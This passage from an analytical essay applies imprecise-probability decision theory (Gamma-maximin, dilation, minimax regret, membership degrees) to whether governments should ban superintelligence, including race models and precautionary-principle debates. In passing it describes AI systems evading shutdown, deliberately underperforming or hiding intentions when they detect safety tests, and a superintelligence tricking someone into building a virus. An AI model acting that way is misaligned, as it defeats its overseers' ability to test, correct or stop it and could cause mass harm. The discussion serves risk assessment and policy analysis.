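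One way to justify a ban that no evidence can overturn is to start with a vacuous range, or one so close to vacuous that no feasible amount of testing narrows it enough. This has a serious drawback, because the government would also have to ignore evidence of danger. Walley thought that vacuous ranges were appropriate for complete ignorance but unlikely to be very useful in practice, whereas nearly vacuous ones can lead to reasonable conclusions. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that a vacuous range is never a legitimate state of belief. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, assumes complete ignorance for mathematical purposes but thinks that people rarely know literally nothing about a quantity they care about. Supporters of the *Statement on Superintelligence* also need a range that isn't vacuous, because the ban they want is conditional, and with a vacuous range the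 government could never learn that development had become safe.

The other way is to add a constraint that comes before any comparison of expected values. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose such a constraint for the design of AI systems. An instruction to shut down would have lexical priority over a system's other tasks, so that no gain from those tasks, however large, could make it permissible to evade shutdown. (Words in a dictionary work the same way, since the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.)

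A legislature could treat a prohibited capability similarly and weigh benefits and drawbacks only among policies that respect the prohibition. If it does this by giving priority to making catastrophe as unlikely as possible, even the smallest difference in that probability outweighs every benefit, as it does when someone counts the loss as infinite. If it simply forbids a kind of act, it needs no probabilities, but it has to justify the ban by ethics or by experience of how institutions fail, neither of which a credal set provides.

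### Wider ranges for higher stakes

Gamma-maximin uses the same range of probabilities however much is at stake. Dividing every payoff in the table by 100, as for a small pilot project, would not change its verdicts. But people often demand firmer evidence for a major decision than for a minor one. The philosophers Brian Hill and Richard Bradley (not the Bradley of Bradley and Steele below) have developed confidence-based rules that take this into account.

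Under such a rule, the government has several ranges for p, one inside another. It might be fairly confident that p is between 1% and 15%, very confident that it is between 1% and 50%, and completely certain only that it is between 0 and 100%. Higher stakes require more confidence, and so a wider range. If the government combines this rule with Gamma-maximin, it can license the pilot using the range from 1% to 15% and ban full deployment using the range from 1% to 50%, even though the ratio of gains to losses is the same for both.

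An older proposal by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin has a similar structure. According to *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010), it rates each distribution for reliability and uses only those that are reliable enough to find an option's lowest expected value.

Confidence-based rules explain why someone with a consistent view of evidence might demand a ban on superintelligence but accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for a new pesticide. They also replace a question of fact with a question of values, because how much confidence a decision requires depends on how cautious the government is, so two governments with identical evidence could reach opposite verdicts.

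Vredenburgh's worry about single decisions and series of decisions applies here too. A regulator who considers fifty releases one at a time might treat each as low-stakes, use the narrow range every time and license them all, while one who considers them together would use the wide range and ban them. The rules don't make a ban permanent, because even the widest range a government uses can shrink with evidence unless it is vacuous.

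### The argument from two bets

Elga thinks that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities, even about the strangest matters. He argues that nobody has a good account of how someone without them should act. In his example of unspecific evidence, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems absurd to put an exact probability on the next object being toothpaste, but on Elga's view a perfectly rational person would have one.

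His argument uses two bets on a proposition H, offered one immediately after the other to someone who cares only about money and knows what is coming:

| Bet | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Taking both bets guarantees $5. Someone with a precise probability for H takes A if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so they always take at least one. Suppose instead that their probability for H ranges from 10% to 80%. Each bet, considered alone, could then have a positive or a negative expected value, so a permissive rule such as E-admissibility allows them to refuse each one. If they refuse both, they end up with nothing when they could have had $5 for certain, which Elga considers plainly irrational.

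A government could make this mistake over a dangerous capability. Let H be the claim that the capability is catastrophic. Bet A then resembles an investment in using the capability, and Bet B an investment in defences against it. Officials who look at each proposal separately could reject both because they lack reliable probabilities, even if the two together would produce a net gain whether or not H is true.

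Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. One is that turning down Bet A should make a person more confident of H, so that they go on to take Bet B. By the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat would make a person confident of rain, though they have learned nothing about the weather. Two other repairs are that a person who turns down A might plan to take B, or might count refusing both bets as irrational even though each refusal is acceptable on its own. Elga replies that once A is gone, taking or refusing B has exactly the same consequences as if A had never existed, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

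One could also evaluate every bet at the midpoint of the range. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of using a range. If the probability of toothpaste ranges from 10% to 80%, a ticket that pays $100 for toothpaste is worth exactly $45, which is as precise as the single probability that people wanted to avoid. His objection also applies to minimax regret in a choice between two options, where a government whose range is 1% to 15% acts as if p were exactly 8%.

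Levi had already accepted that a person might refuse both bets, and he saw no obligation to use the same distribution in two separate decisions. Seamus Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also think that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even if every decision rule for credal sets failed, people might still be right to suspend judgement about probabilities, just as difficulty choosing between incomparable goods doesn't prove that all goods are comparable.

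*Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* later conceded that Elga's argument doesn't apply to Gamma-maximin if the person looks ahead. Someone who has taken Bet A will also take B, because the pair guarantees $5 while A alone might have a negative expected value. Someone who has refused A will also refuse B and get nothing. A person who foresees this compares $5 with nothing and takes both bets. The same reasoning would lead a cautious government to invest in both the capability and the defences, if it treated them as parts of one decision.

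### Evidence that widens the range

Gamma-maximin escapes the two bets but has a stranger defect, which Elga also mentions. It sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

Suppose analysts agree that p is exactly 20%. A warning light comes on if the capability is catastrophic, unless someone has crossed its wires, in which case it comes on if the capability is safe. Nobody knows anything about the wires, so the probability that they are correct, x, could be anything from 0 to 1. If the light comes on, the new probability of catastrophe is

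0.2x / [0.2x + 0.8(1 − x)]

which can also be anything from 0 to 1. The same is true if the light stays off. Either way, a precise 20% becomes a vacuous range. This widening is called dilation.

Before anyone looks at the light, the licence has an expected value of 32, so a government following Gamma-maximin would issue it. If the government looks first, it imposes the ban, which is worth 0, whatever the light shows. Because it can foresee this, it would give up as much as 32 in expected value to avoid looking. Its choices are also dynamically inconsistent. At the outset, its best plan is to issue the licence whatever the light shows, but it abandons that plan after looking, even though the plan already covered every result.

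The philosopher Roger White thinks that dilation discredits imprecise probabilities. He argues that if you know what you will believe tomorrow whatever you learn, you should believe it today, so p should have been vacuous from the start. Defenders answer that the light is relevant to anyone who thinks the wires are more likely to be correct than crossed, or the reverse. When the light comes on, an analyst who trusts the wires should become more worried and one who distrusts them should become less worried, so their disagreement grows even though both respond sensibly.

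They also deny that the government believes the same thing in both cases. If an electrician then finds that the wires are correct, p goes to 100% if the light is on and to 0 if it is off. The two ranges look identical only because they leave out how p depends on the wires. This answers much of White's objection, though it doesn't remove the incentive to avoid information. Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* examines whether a different updating rule, or a limit on which credal sets are reasonable, could prevent or reduce dilation.

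Other decision rules do better in this example. With a vacuous range, minimax regret still leads to the licence and E-admissibility permits it, so a government following either rule need not avoid the light.

Knowing a little about the wires also helps. If analysts put the chance that the wiring is correct between 50% and 90%, p ranges from 20% to 69% when the light comes on and from 2.7% to 20% when it stays off. Gamma-maximin then leads to a ban if the light is on and a licence if it is off, as one would hope. A similar difficulty arises in AI testing because, as Häggström warns, a model can perform below its abilities when it detects a test. A regulator that has no idea whether a passed test indicates safety or concealment may be more uncertain after the test than before and, if it follows Gamma-maximin, may then ban a system it would have licensed without the test.

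Precise probabilities also have a problem when people know very little. Martin discusses a theorem about methods that turn data into a single probability distribution for an unknown quantity. For any probability and any frequency below 100%, a method of the usual continuous kind will give some false hypothesis more than that probability at least that often. He concludes that people who start without prior information need imprecise tools to reach reliable conclusions. The theorem doesn't rebut Elga's argument, which concerns choices.

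### Enforcing a requirement

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, use credal sets for a different purpose. They imagine a regulator who has already decided what AI systems must do but cannot see inside them and can only run tests, whose results vary by chance. Each system has an evidence distribution, which gives the probability of every possible test result and is known to the provider but not the regulator.

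Providers pay a fee to enter the market and then choose from a menu of contracts, which Singh and colleagues call licences. Each contract caps the price a provider may charge, based on the provider's test results. The menu works perfectly if every provider that violates the requirement expects to earn no more than the fee under any contract, while every compliant provider expects to earn more than the fee under at least one. Violators then choose to stay out. The central theorem is that such a menu exists if and only if the evidence distributions of all non-compliant systems form a credal set, meaning a closed and convex set.

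Convexity matters because providers can mix models. Suppose the requirement is at least 60% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 90% for the first group and 50% for the second, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider who picks between them at random for each user scores 70% for both groups and passes, without improving either model. A contract that deters providers from offering either model alone also deters them from offering the mixture, because the mixture's expected revenue is the average of the two models' expected revenues. The regulator must therefore either let some violators in or keep out a provider whose results meet the requirement.

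Checklists often have this flaw because a system that fails any one test is non-compliant, and the union of the sets of systems that fail each test is rarely convex. One remedy is to treat every mixture of non-compliant distributions as non-compliant, which deters all violators but shuts out some compliant providers. Another is to change the requirement, for instance to a weighted average of accuracy across groups.

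Singh and colleagues simulated a provider who mixed three forbidden evidence distributions in equal parts. A regulator who tested the results against each of the three separately granted a profitable licence, while one who tested them against every possible mixture did not. Another experiment used photographs of birds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The entry fee was 15 and the highest possible revenue was 250. A provider whose model was trained to resist this shortcut earned the maximum revenue, while one with an ordinary model did not earn back the fee.

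The theorem concerns enforcement, not whether to ban anything. Its credal set contains the test results that forbidden systems might produce, not the probabilities of catastrophe that a government considers possible, and the theorem applies whether or not the requirement is wise. It also assumes that providers enter the market only when they expect a profit, so no contract on the menu would deter a developer willing to lose money to release a dangerous system.

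## Does a ban have a worst case of its own?

A ban may also fail to stop developers who are willing to lose money. The running example has left them out so far because it assumes that a ban always works and makes nothing worse. Critics of worst-case reasoning reject that assumption. If banning a capability can also end in catastrophe, governments that follow a rule of avoiding catastrophes may have to allow it.

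### The paralysis objection

The best-known version of this argument is in Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002). He attacks a strong precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. In its "prohibitory" form, the principle bans any activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk. Sunstein's objection is that the principle "leads in no direction at all", rather than that it is too strict. He argues that strict regulation, inaction and everything in between create risks, so the principle forbids them all.

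A government that demands long trials before it approves a medicine protects patients from unsafe drugs, but some patients will die waiting for a drug that works. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Sunstein thinks people overlook such trade-offs partly because they feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, and partly because they wrongly assume nature is benign. This loss aversion would tend to favour a ban on AI, since people would see deaths caused by an AI system as a loss, but a cure that nobody discovers as only a forgone gain.

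Maximin doesn't paralyse a government in this way. It still ranks the options when all of them could end terribly, unless their worst outcomes are equally bad.

The philosopher Neil Manson (2002) raised a different difficulty. He showed that one can build many different precautionary principles by varying the type of damage, the standard of evidence and the remedy. One of them, the catastrophe principle, requires a remedy whenever an activity might possibly cause a catastrophe, however weak the evidence. Manson compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A well-known objection is that there might instead be a god who rewards only unbelievers, and then the same reasoning supports disbelief. Likewise, anyone with some imagination can describe how a ban might lead to a catastrophe, so the catastrophe principle also counts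 against the ban.

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, claimed that no version of the precautionary principle can reasonably guide decisions that may be fatal. He listed conditions he thought any reasonable decision rule should satisfy and proved in two theorems that the principle cannot satisfy them all. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved related results about how hard it is to combine the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. For example, a government that always prefers the option less likely to end in catastrophe must refuse a cure for cancer that adds a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, although most people think a large enough benefit can outweigh a small enough risk.

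Stewart (2025) reports in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that opinion on Peterson's result is divided. Boyer-Kassem disputed it in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*. Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that his critic had not questioned the theorem's validity, and Boyer-Kassem still maintains that nobody has shown the principle to be incoherent. A valid theorem does not settle which of the conflicting conditions to give up. Someone who follows maximin already refuses to trade catastrophic risks for ordinary gains, so this kind of conflict should trouble them less than the possibility that the ban itself ends in disaster.

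### Adding a third state to the table

Suppose the government recognises a third state, in which the capability is safe and people need it to stop another disaster, such as a pandemic. In that state, a ban causes a loss of 1,000.

| Option | Capability proves safe | Capability proves catastrophic | Capability would avert another disaster | Worst payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
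| Licence | 60 | −80 | 50 | −80 |
| Allow | 100 | −900 | 100 | −900 |

With the third state added, maximin leads to the licence, or to allowing the capability if the only other option is a ban. With just the original two states, it led to a ban whether or not a licence was an option.

Under maximin, the ban loses to the licence if the other disaster brings the ban's payoff below −80, and to unrestricted use if it brings the payoff below −900. Minimax regret already favoured the licence. In a choice between only Ban and Allow, the largest regret is now 1,100 for Ban and 900 for Allow, so minimax regret also switches to Allow.

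Expected value also changes, but by an amount that depends on how likely the new state is. Let q be its probability, and let p still be the probability that the capability proves catastrophic. The expected values are:

- Ban: −1,000q
- Licence: 60 − 140p − 10q
- Allow: 100 − 1,000p

The ban beats Allow if p exceeds q by more than ten percentage points. It beats the licence only if p is above 42.9% when q is zero, 49.9% when q is 1% and 78.2% when q is 5%. Once q is above about 7.1%, the ban can't beat the licence at all.

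If q is one in a million, these thresholds hardly move, but the maximin choice still reverses. A supporter of the ban could reverse it again by adding a fourth state, in which the capability causes a loss of 5,000 even under a licence. If both sides may add any state they can imagine, maximin favours whichever side has described the worse disaster.

### A rival who keeps going

Many critics of a ban on superintelligence think that a less careful developer would keep developing it in secret or abroad. In October 2025, an American Enterprise Institute commentary warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment.

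Falling behind a rival is bad for a country but need not be catastrophic for humanity. The more serious fear is that a ban would stop careful developers while careless ones continued. In the running example, the ban's payoff in the catastrophic state would then fall from 0 to −900 or lower, and maximin would no longer favour Ban over Allow. Alibaba's plans are evidence that a rival wants to build such systems, but not that it would take fewer precautions or defy an international agreement.

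Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, examine when rival states would have reason to stop. In their game-theoretic model, two states each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states equally. A state that pauses takes no such risk. State i, facing rival j, has an expected payoff of

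P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

Here s is the chance that the winner avoids catastrophe, which is 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for a state that pauses. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing even if the winner avoids catastrophe.

Take two equally capable states, with W at 1 and the model's uncertainty about who would win set low. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. If a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good, one state's payoffs are:

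| Own choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Race | 0.08 | −0.33 |

In the model, a mutual pause is stable once C is above about 1.6, but pausing while a rival races makes sense only if C is above about 8.9. Between those values, each state should do whatever the other does, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and which one they end up with depends on trust. Below 1.6, both states race. If one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the other races to overtake it. A smaller prize lowers both thresholds, to about 0.8 and 5.9 if a safe loser still gets 30% of what the winner gets.

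The model is a good counterexample to the claim that a moratorium can never be in a state's own interest. But states give up much less under its "pause" than under a ban, because when both pause, one of them still wins and gets superintelligence without risk. The model therefore leaves out harms such as a lost cure or a ban that lasts too long. If a mutual ban instead meant that nobody got superintelligence, and each state valued this at 0, the same as a safe loss, a state would be tempted to race alone as long as 0.85 was greater than 0.15C. The ban would then be stable only if C were above about 5.7, rather than 1.6.

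Roussel and colleagues also assume a known probability of catastrophe and use expected utility, so a government that has no idea of the odds can't use the model. They chose 15% for that probability after looking at surveys in which the median forecast for extinction was about 5%, while an earlier survey put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. They acknowledge that real states decide repeatedly, that more than two may compete, and that the loser of the race might still build its own system. They also leave out the option of continuing with more attention to safety, which would resemble a licence, the ban's main competitor in the running example.

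The paper is a preprint that has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Much of its evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control dates from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that the major powers still seem to think racing is worth the risk, and that problems of trust and verification might prevent a moratorium even if they changed their minds. One reader objected that the race is mostly an American idea and that China is more interested in spreading cheap models through its industry. If that is right, the AEI commentary overstates the danger of stopping first.

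### Lost benefits, lasting bans and enforcement

Even a ban that everyone obeys does harm. Bostrom gives one estimate of that harm by counting the people who die every day while cures are delayed. But to justify the third state in the table, a critic has to identify a possible disaster that would arrive during the ban and that only the banned capability could stop.

Some people who give great weight to the far future think such a disaster is bound to come eventually. They argue that without advanced AI, humanity would stagnate until an asteroid or a volcanic eruption destroyed it, having achieved only a tiny fraction of its potential. This may be a serious objection to a permanent ban, but it hardly counts against a shorter one. Suppose natural disasters have a 1 in 300,000 chance of ending our species in any given year, which is consistent with how long it has already survived. The risk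 is then less than 0.02% over a 50-year ban, but about 28% over 100,000 years.

Disasters that people cause, such as an engineered pandemic, could come much sooner. But advanced AI might help attackers as well as defenders, and weaker AI tools that remain legal might be enough for defence. So whether a ban would leave people helpless depends on which capability it covers.

People disagree about how long a ban would last. Critics of an indefinite pause expect that governments would struggle to lift it, for two reasons. If an AI system can hide its intentions during tests, developers may never be able to prove that it is safe. And if computers and methods keep improving during the ban, lifting it would release years of progress at once, so governments might grow more reluctant the longer they waited.

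A temporary halt can be lifted or become permanent. Biologists halted some research on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed it under safety guidelines within a few years. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months, never restarted them, and closed its last reactors in 2023. But an earlier government had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power, so the suspension may have revived an existing policy more than it created a new one.

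A long ban would also need more and more policing, because training an AI system keeps getting cheaper. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that, in computer vision, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result about every nine months, though the estimate is very uncertain. If both trends continued for ten years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $6,000. A ban would slow both trends, but a government could stop them only by controlling chip factories and the exchange of ideas as well as the largest companies.

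In an earlier paper about cheap and destructive technologies, Bostrom imagined that this might lead to everyone having to wear a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones that alerts the police to suspicious behaviour. A government with such powers might never give them up. His thought experiment isn't evidence that an AI ban would require such measures, and governments might well abandon a ban before going that far. The ban would then fail in a different way, by letting secret developers through. The two dangers partly offset each other, since the surveillance that critics fear would also make secret development harder.

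Unrestricted development could also concentrate power. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race, partly because he fears that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats that fear as reasonable but adds that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. It also argues that the United States is unlikely to reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war. If the government's table lists tyranny as a possible result of banning AI, it should also list tyranny as a possible result of allowing AI.

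### Many bans at once

Sunstein's warning that a society following maximin could exhaust its budget also applies to bans. A ban uses little public money, but it reduces a society's income and how much it learns. If each ban cut national income by 5%, twenty bans would leave 36% of it. No single ban would be ruinous, but together they would leave the country much less able to pay for hospitals and flood defences.

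This argument works best against a government that considers hazards one at a time. If the government considers them together, maximin may give it no reason to act on any of them. Suppose there are twenty possible causes of extinction and the government can afford to remove only five. Extinction remains the worst case whether it removes five or none. Removing five is obviously worthwhile if it costs little, because it makes extinction less likely, but maximin ignores probabilities.

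The same problem affects a ban on superintelligence. If nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also cause extinction, the ban doesn't improve the worst case. Its supporters can still appeal to maximin if they leave those dangers out of the decision table as unrelated to the decision, but critics who think AI could protect people from a pandemic will want to include them.

### Holding the ban to the same standard

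The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a way out of the paralysis objection in his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Under one version of the principle that he favours, society should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could lead to a catastrophe. Requiring a plausible mechanism excludes some far-fetched scenarios. But the paralysis returns if the restriction could also lead to a catastrophe by a plausible mechanism.

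Steel therefore requires precautions to be consistent. According to a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. If it does, a different version is needed, such as one with a stricter standard of evidence or a milder remedy. A second requirement, efficiency, favours the less costly of the precautions that meet the first.

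Under Steel's consistency test, campaigners must examine their own remedy as closely as the danger it is meant to prevent. Suppose the standard for acting against a danger is a plausible mechanism by which it leads to extinction. Someone proposes that one country alone should ban superintelligence, and critics reply that a less careful developer abroad would then build it first. If their mechanism is plausible, the same standard counts against the ban, which fails the test. An international ban with good inspections might pass, and so might a licence.

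It can't settle whether the critics' mechanism is plausible, which is often what the two sides disagree about. It also leaves some room for manipulation. A campaigner could raise the standard of evidence to a level that the danger from AI just meets and the danger from the ban just misses, and an AI company could do the opposite. To prevent this, a government would have to set the standard before it knew which side would benefit.

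Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic works similarly if it is applied to both sides. According to Hopster, all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. The requirement excludes Manson's imaginary chains of events, and probably also an asteroid that arrives during a ten-year ban and that only superintelligence can deflect. But secret development seems at least as realistic as some of the catastrophes people fear from AI, and a government that counts both as realistic must return to the three-state table. Judging which threats are realistic is a separate problem.

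### Is extinction worse than anything a ban could cause?

Supporters of a ban can accept that it has a worst case and still argue that extinction would be worse, because a society that is poorer or less free might still recover. On this view, Allow's payoff of −900 in the three-state table is far too high. If we change it to −90,000, maximin again favours Ban over Allow, because Ban's worst payoff is −1,000.

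The licence still beats the ban, because its worst payoff is −80. The reply therefore succeeds against a licence only if safeguards could fail badly enough to cause a loss of more than 1,000. Häggström's doubts about safety tests give some reason to think safeguards could fail that badly.

The reply also assumes that nothing a ban causes could be as bad as extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord's widely used definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction, and some people may think an endless, cruel tyranny would be the worst of these. A supporter of the ban can reasonably answer that regulating AI is unlikely to lead to a permanent world tyranny, but maximin doesn't allow them to discount an outcome because it is unlikely.

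The hardest case is a ban that still leads to extinction because a secret developer builds the forbidden system. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% if governments allow the capability and 2% under a ban that some developers evade. Most people would consider that difference a powerful argument for the ban, but it doesn't matter under maximin because extinction is the worst case either way. To use the argument, supporters of the ban have to claim that extinction is less likely under it, which requires at least a rough comparison of probabilities.

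## Which catastrophes count, and can their chances be estimated?

Someone has to decide which catastrophes to consider before comparing the chance of extinction with and without a ban. Under maximin and minimax regret, adding or omitting a single state can determine the recommendation. Adding the disaster that only the banned capability could avert did so for maximin. If the government removes "capability proves catastrophic" from the original table, Allow has the highest payoff in the only remaining state, so every rule recommends it. With that state included, maximin recommends a ban, however unlikely the catastrophe.

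In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski connect the length of the list of possible states to dominance. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some. A government whose list is too short will wrongly dismiss some options as dominated, including a ban if the list omits the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. If the list is too long, the government will keep options that it should have dismissed.

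### What makes a threat realistic

Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic seems to depend on probability, because someone has to judge which threats are too unlikely to count. If the threshold is a number, such as one in a million, a tiny difference in probability can determine whether a catastrophe settles the decision under maximin or is ignored. Phillips-Robins notes that some American agencies disregard risks below a set probability, and that the Supreme Court has sometimes let them treat small, uncertain risks as zero. He thinks agencies should not ignore a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary threshold.

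Steel avoids a numerical threshold by asking for a known mechanism, which explains how a catastrophe could happen but not how often it would. For extinction through AI, the mechanism people describe most often is an engineered virus. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that a superintelligent system could trick a person into building and releasing one. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it might not need human help if it could use an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, answers that the ingredients, temperature and order of steps all have to be right, and that the attempt would more likely fail.

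Xing's objection is about probability. He doesn't say that the mechanism is impossible, so a government that required only a mechanism would put the virus on its list, and maximin would then support a ban. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, sets a stricter standard: a claim that evidence could prove or disprove. Few of the extinction scenarios come with such a test. But excluding every catastrophe that nobody can test for in advance would also exclude some real ones.

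Another way is to settle for a lower bound. Officials might be confident that the probability of catastrophe, p, is at least 1% while having no idea whether it is 2% or 60%. That gives them a reason to list the catastrophe without a full probability distribution. This approach openly relies on some probability, which raises the question of why the government should not rely on it further. If the bound is above 10%, expected value already favours Ban over Allow without maximin. If the bound is 1%, officials applying maximin use it to list the catastrophe but ignore it when choosing between Ban and Allow.

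### Degrees of membership

Dominitz and Manski think the trouble is that standard decision theory treats each state as either possible or impossible. They instead give each state s a degree of membership in the set of possible states, μ(s), which ranges from 0 (impossible) to 1 (full membership). The idea comes from fuzzy set theory, which allows partial membership in a set.

Degrees of membership look like probabilities but don't have to add up to one, so a government can raise one state's membership without lowering any other's. Dominitz and Manski also interpret the two differently, with a probability measuring how likely a state is if the truth is somewhere on the list, and membership measuring how firmly the state belongs on the list at all.

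To use memberships, the government multiplies each regret by the membership of its state, then picks the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest:

minₐ maxₛ μ(s) r(a, s)

In the choice between Ban and Allow, the largest unweighted regrets are 100 for Ban and 900 for Allow, so the government bans the capability. If the safe state has a membership of 1 and the catastrophic state only 0.1, the regret of 900 shrinks to 90 while Ban's regret stays at 100, so the government allows the capability. The decision changes when the catastrophic state's membership is 100/900, or about 0.11. A remote catastrophe therefore still counts, but listing it is no longer enough to give it full weight.

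With two options and two states, this method is nearly the same as using probabilities. Dividing the memberships 1 and 0.1 by their sum gives probabilities of 90.9% and 9.1%, and maximising expected value with those probabilities also leads to Allow. With more states, the two methods can lead to different decisions. Suppose the capability could end in ten different catastrophes, each with a membership of 0.1 and a loss of 900. The rule uses only the largest weighted regret, which for Allow is still 90, so the government allows the capability. If it added up the weighted payoffs instead, Allow would come to 100 − 900 = −800, and the government would ban the capability. Ignoring the number of catastrophes is a serious defect when the ten dangers really are separate, but an advantage when someone has merely split one danger into ten descriptions.

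Dominitz and Manski also tried weighting maximin by multiplying each payoff by its state's membership. They found that the weighted rule never prefers a dominated option, but fails the other two of their three tests for a reasonable rule. One of those tests requires that a state with zero membership make no difference to the choice. If every payoff is positive, multiplying by zero makes an impossible state the worst case for every option, so all the options tie.

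The remaining test is that giving more weight to a state should never move the choice away from the option that is best in that state. Add 1,000 to every payoff in the table, which makes no difference to ordinary maximin. Ban is now worth 1,000 in both states, and Allow is worth 1,100 if the capability is safe and 100 if it is catastrophic. Let the safe state have a membership of 0.05. If the catastrophic state has a membership of 0.4, the lowest weighted payoffs are 50 for Ban and 40 for Allow, so the government bans the capability. If that membership rises to 1, they are 50 and 55, so taking the catastrophe more seriously leads the government to allow it. (Dominitz and Manski's own example uses only negative payoffs, for which this reversal cannot happen, but it can with positive ones.)

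With the table's original payoffs, maximin still produces a ban after weighting whenever the catastrophe's membership is above zero, because Ban's lowest weighted payoff is 0 and Allow's is −900 times that membership.

### Leaving room for surprises

Some dangers can't be listed because nobody has thought of them. Dominitz and Manski add a single residual state to the list to cover whatever it leaves out. Because nobody can describe this state, nobody knows its payoffs. Other economists have proposed a probability distribution over those payoffs, but Dominitz and Manski require only limits on how much better or worse one option could be than another.

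Suppose the residual state has a membership of 0.06, and that in this state allowing the capability could turn out up to 2,000 units worse than banning it, but never better. The largest weighted regret there is 0.06 × 2,000 = 120 for allowing and 0 for banning.

| Option | Safe (membership 1) | Catastrophic (0.1) | Residual (0.06) | Largest weighted regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ban | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
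| Allow | 0 | 90 | 120 | 120 |

The government now bans a capability that it would have allowed if it had considered only the labelled states. If it added up weighted payoffs instead, it would reach no verdict, because allowing is ahead by 100 − 90 = 10 in the labelled states and the residual state could reduce that lead by anything from 0 to 120. The ban would be clearly better only if the government knew that allowing was at least 167 worse than banning in the residual state.

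This is how Dominitz and Manski interpret the precautionary principle. They start from the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who wrote in 2013 that precaution makes sense when regulators understand the consequences of one option well and the other is open to unpleasant surprises. The principle is then an assumption about surprises that can be used with more than one decision rule, which makes it easier to see what supporters and critics of a ban disagree about. The case for a ban depends mostly on assuming that allowing can never turn out better, and Sunstein's "miracles" are a reason to reject that assumption. If the ban could also turn out up to 2,000 worse, its largest weighted regret would be 120 as well, and the two options would tie.

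The case for the licence depends on the same kind of assumption. The licence's largest weighted regret in the labelled states is 40, compared with 100 for the ban, so it beats the ban unless an unforeseen failure could make it more than about 1,667 worse than the ban in the residual state.

Someone still has to choose the memberships. A membership of 0.04 for the residual state would make Allow's regret there 80 and make Allow the preferred option again, and it's hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish 0.04 from 0.06. Dominitz and Manski call the choice a subjective task for the decision maker, and admit that people may find it difficult to attach any number to the residual state. They plan to ask real decision makers for their memberships and see how they use them. They also leave open whether evidence should change memberships, roughly as it changes probabilities, or whether a government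 should commit in advance to a plan, such as issuing a licence if certain tests succeed, and keep the memberships fixed whatever the tests show.

In a dispute over a ban, the interested parties would contest these numbers. A company asked for the membership of a catastrophe would have the same motive for "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues describe, and campaigners would have the opposite motive. A practical advantage of memberships over a simple list is that they express the disagreement in numbers that outsiders can inspect.

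### Can anyone estimate the risk?

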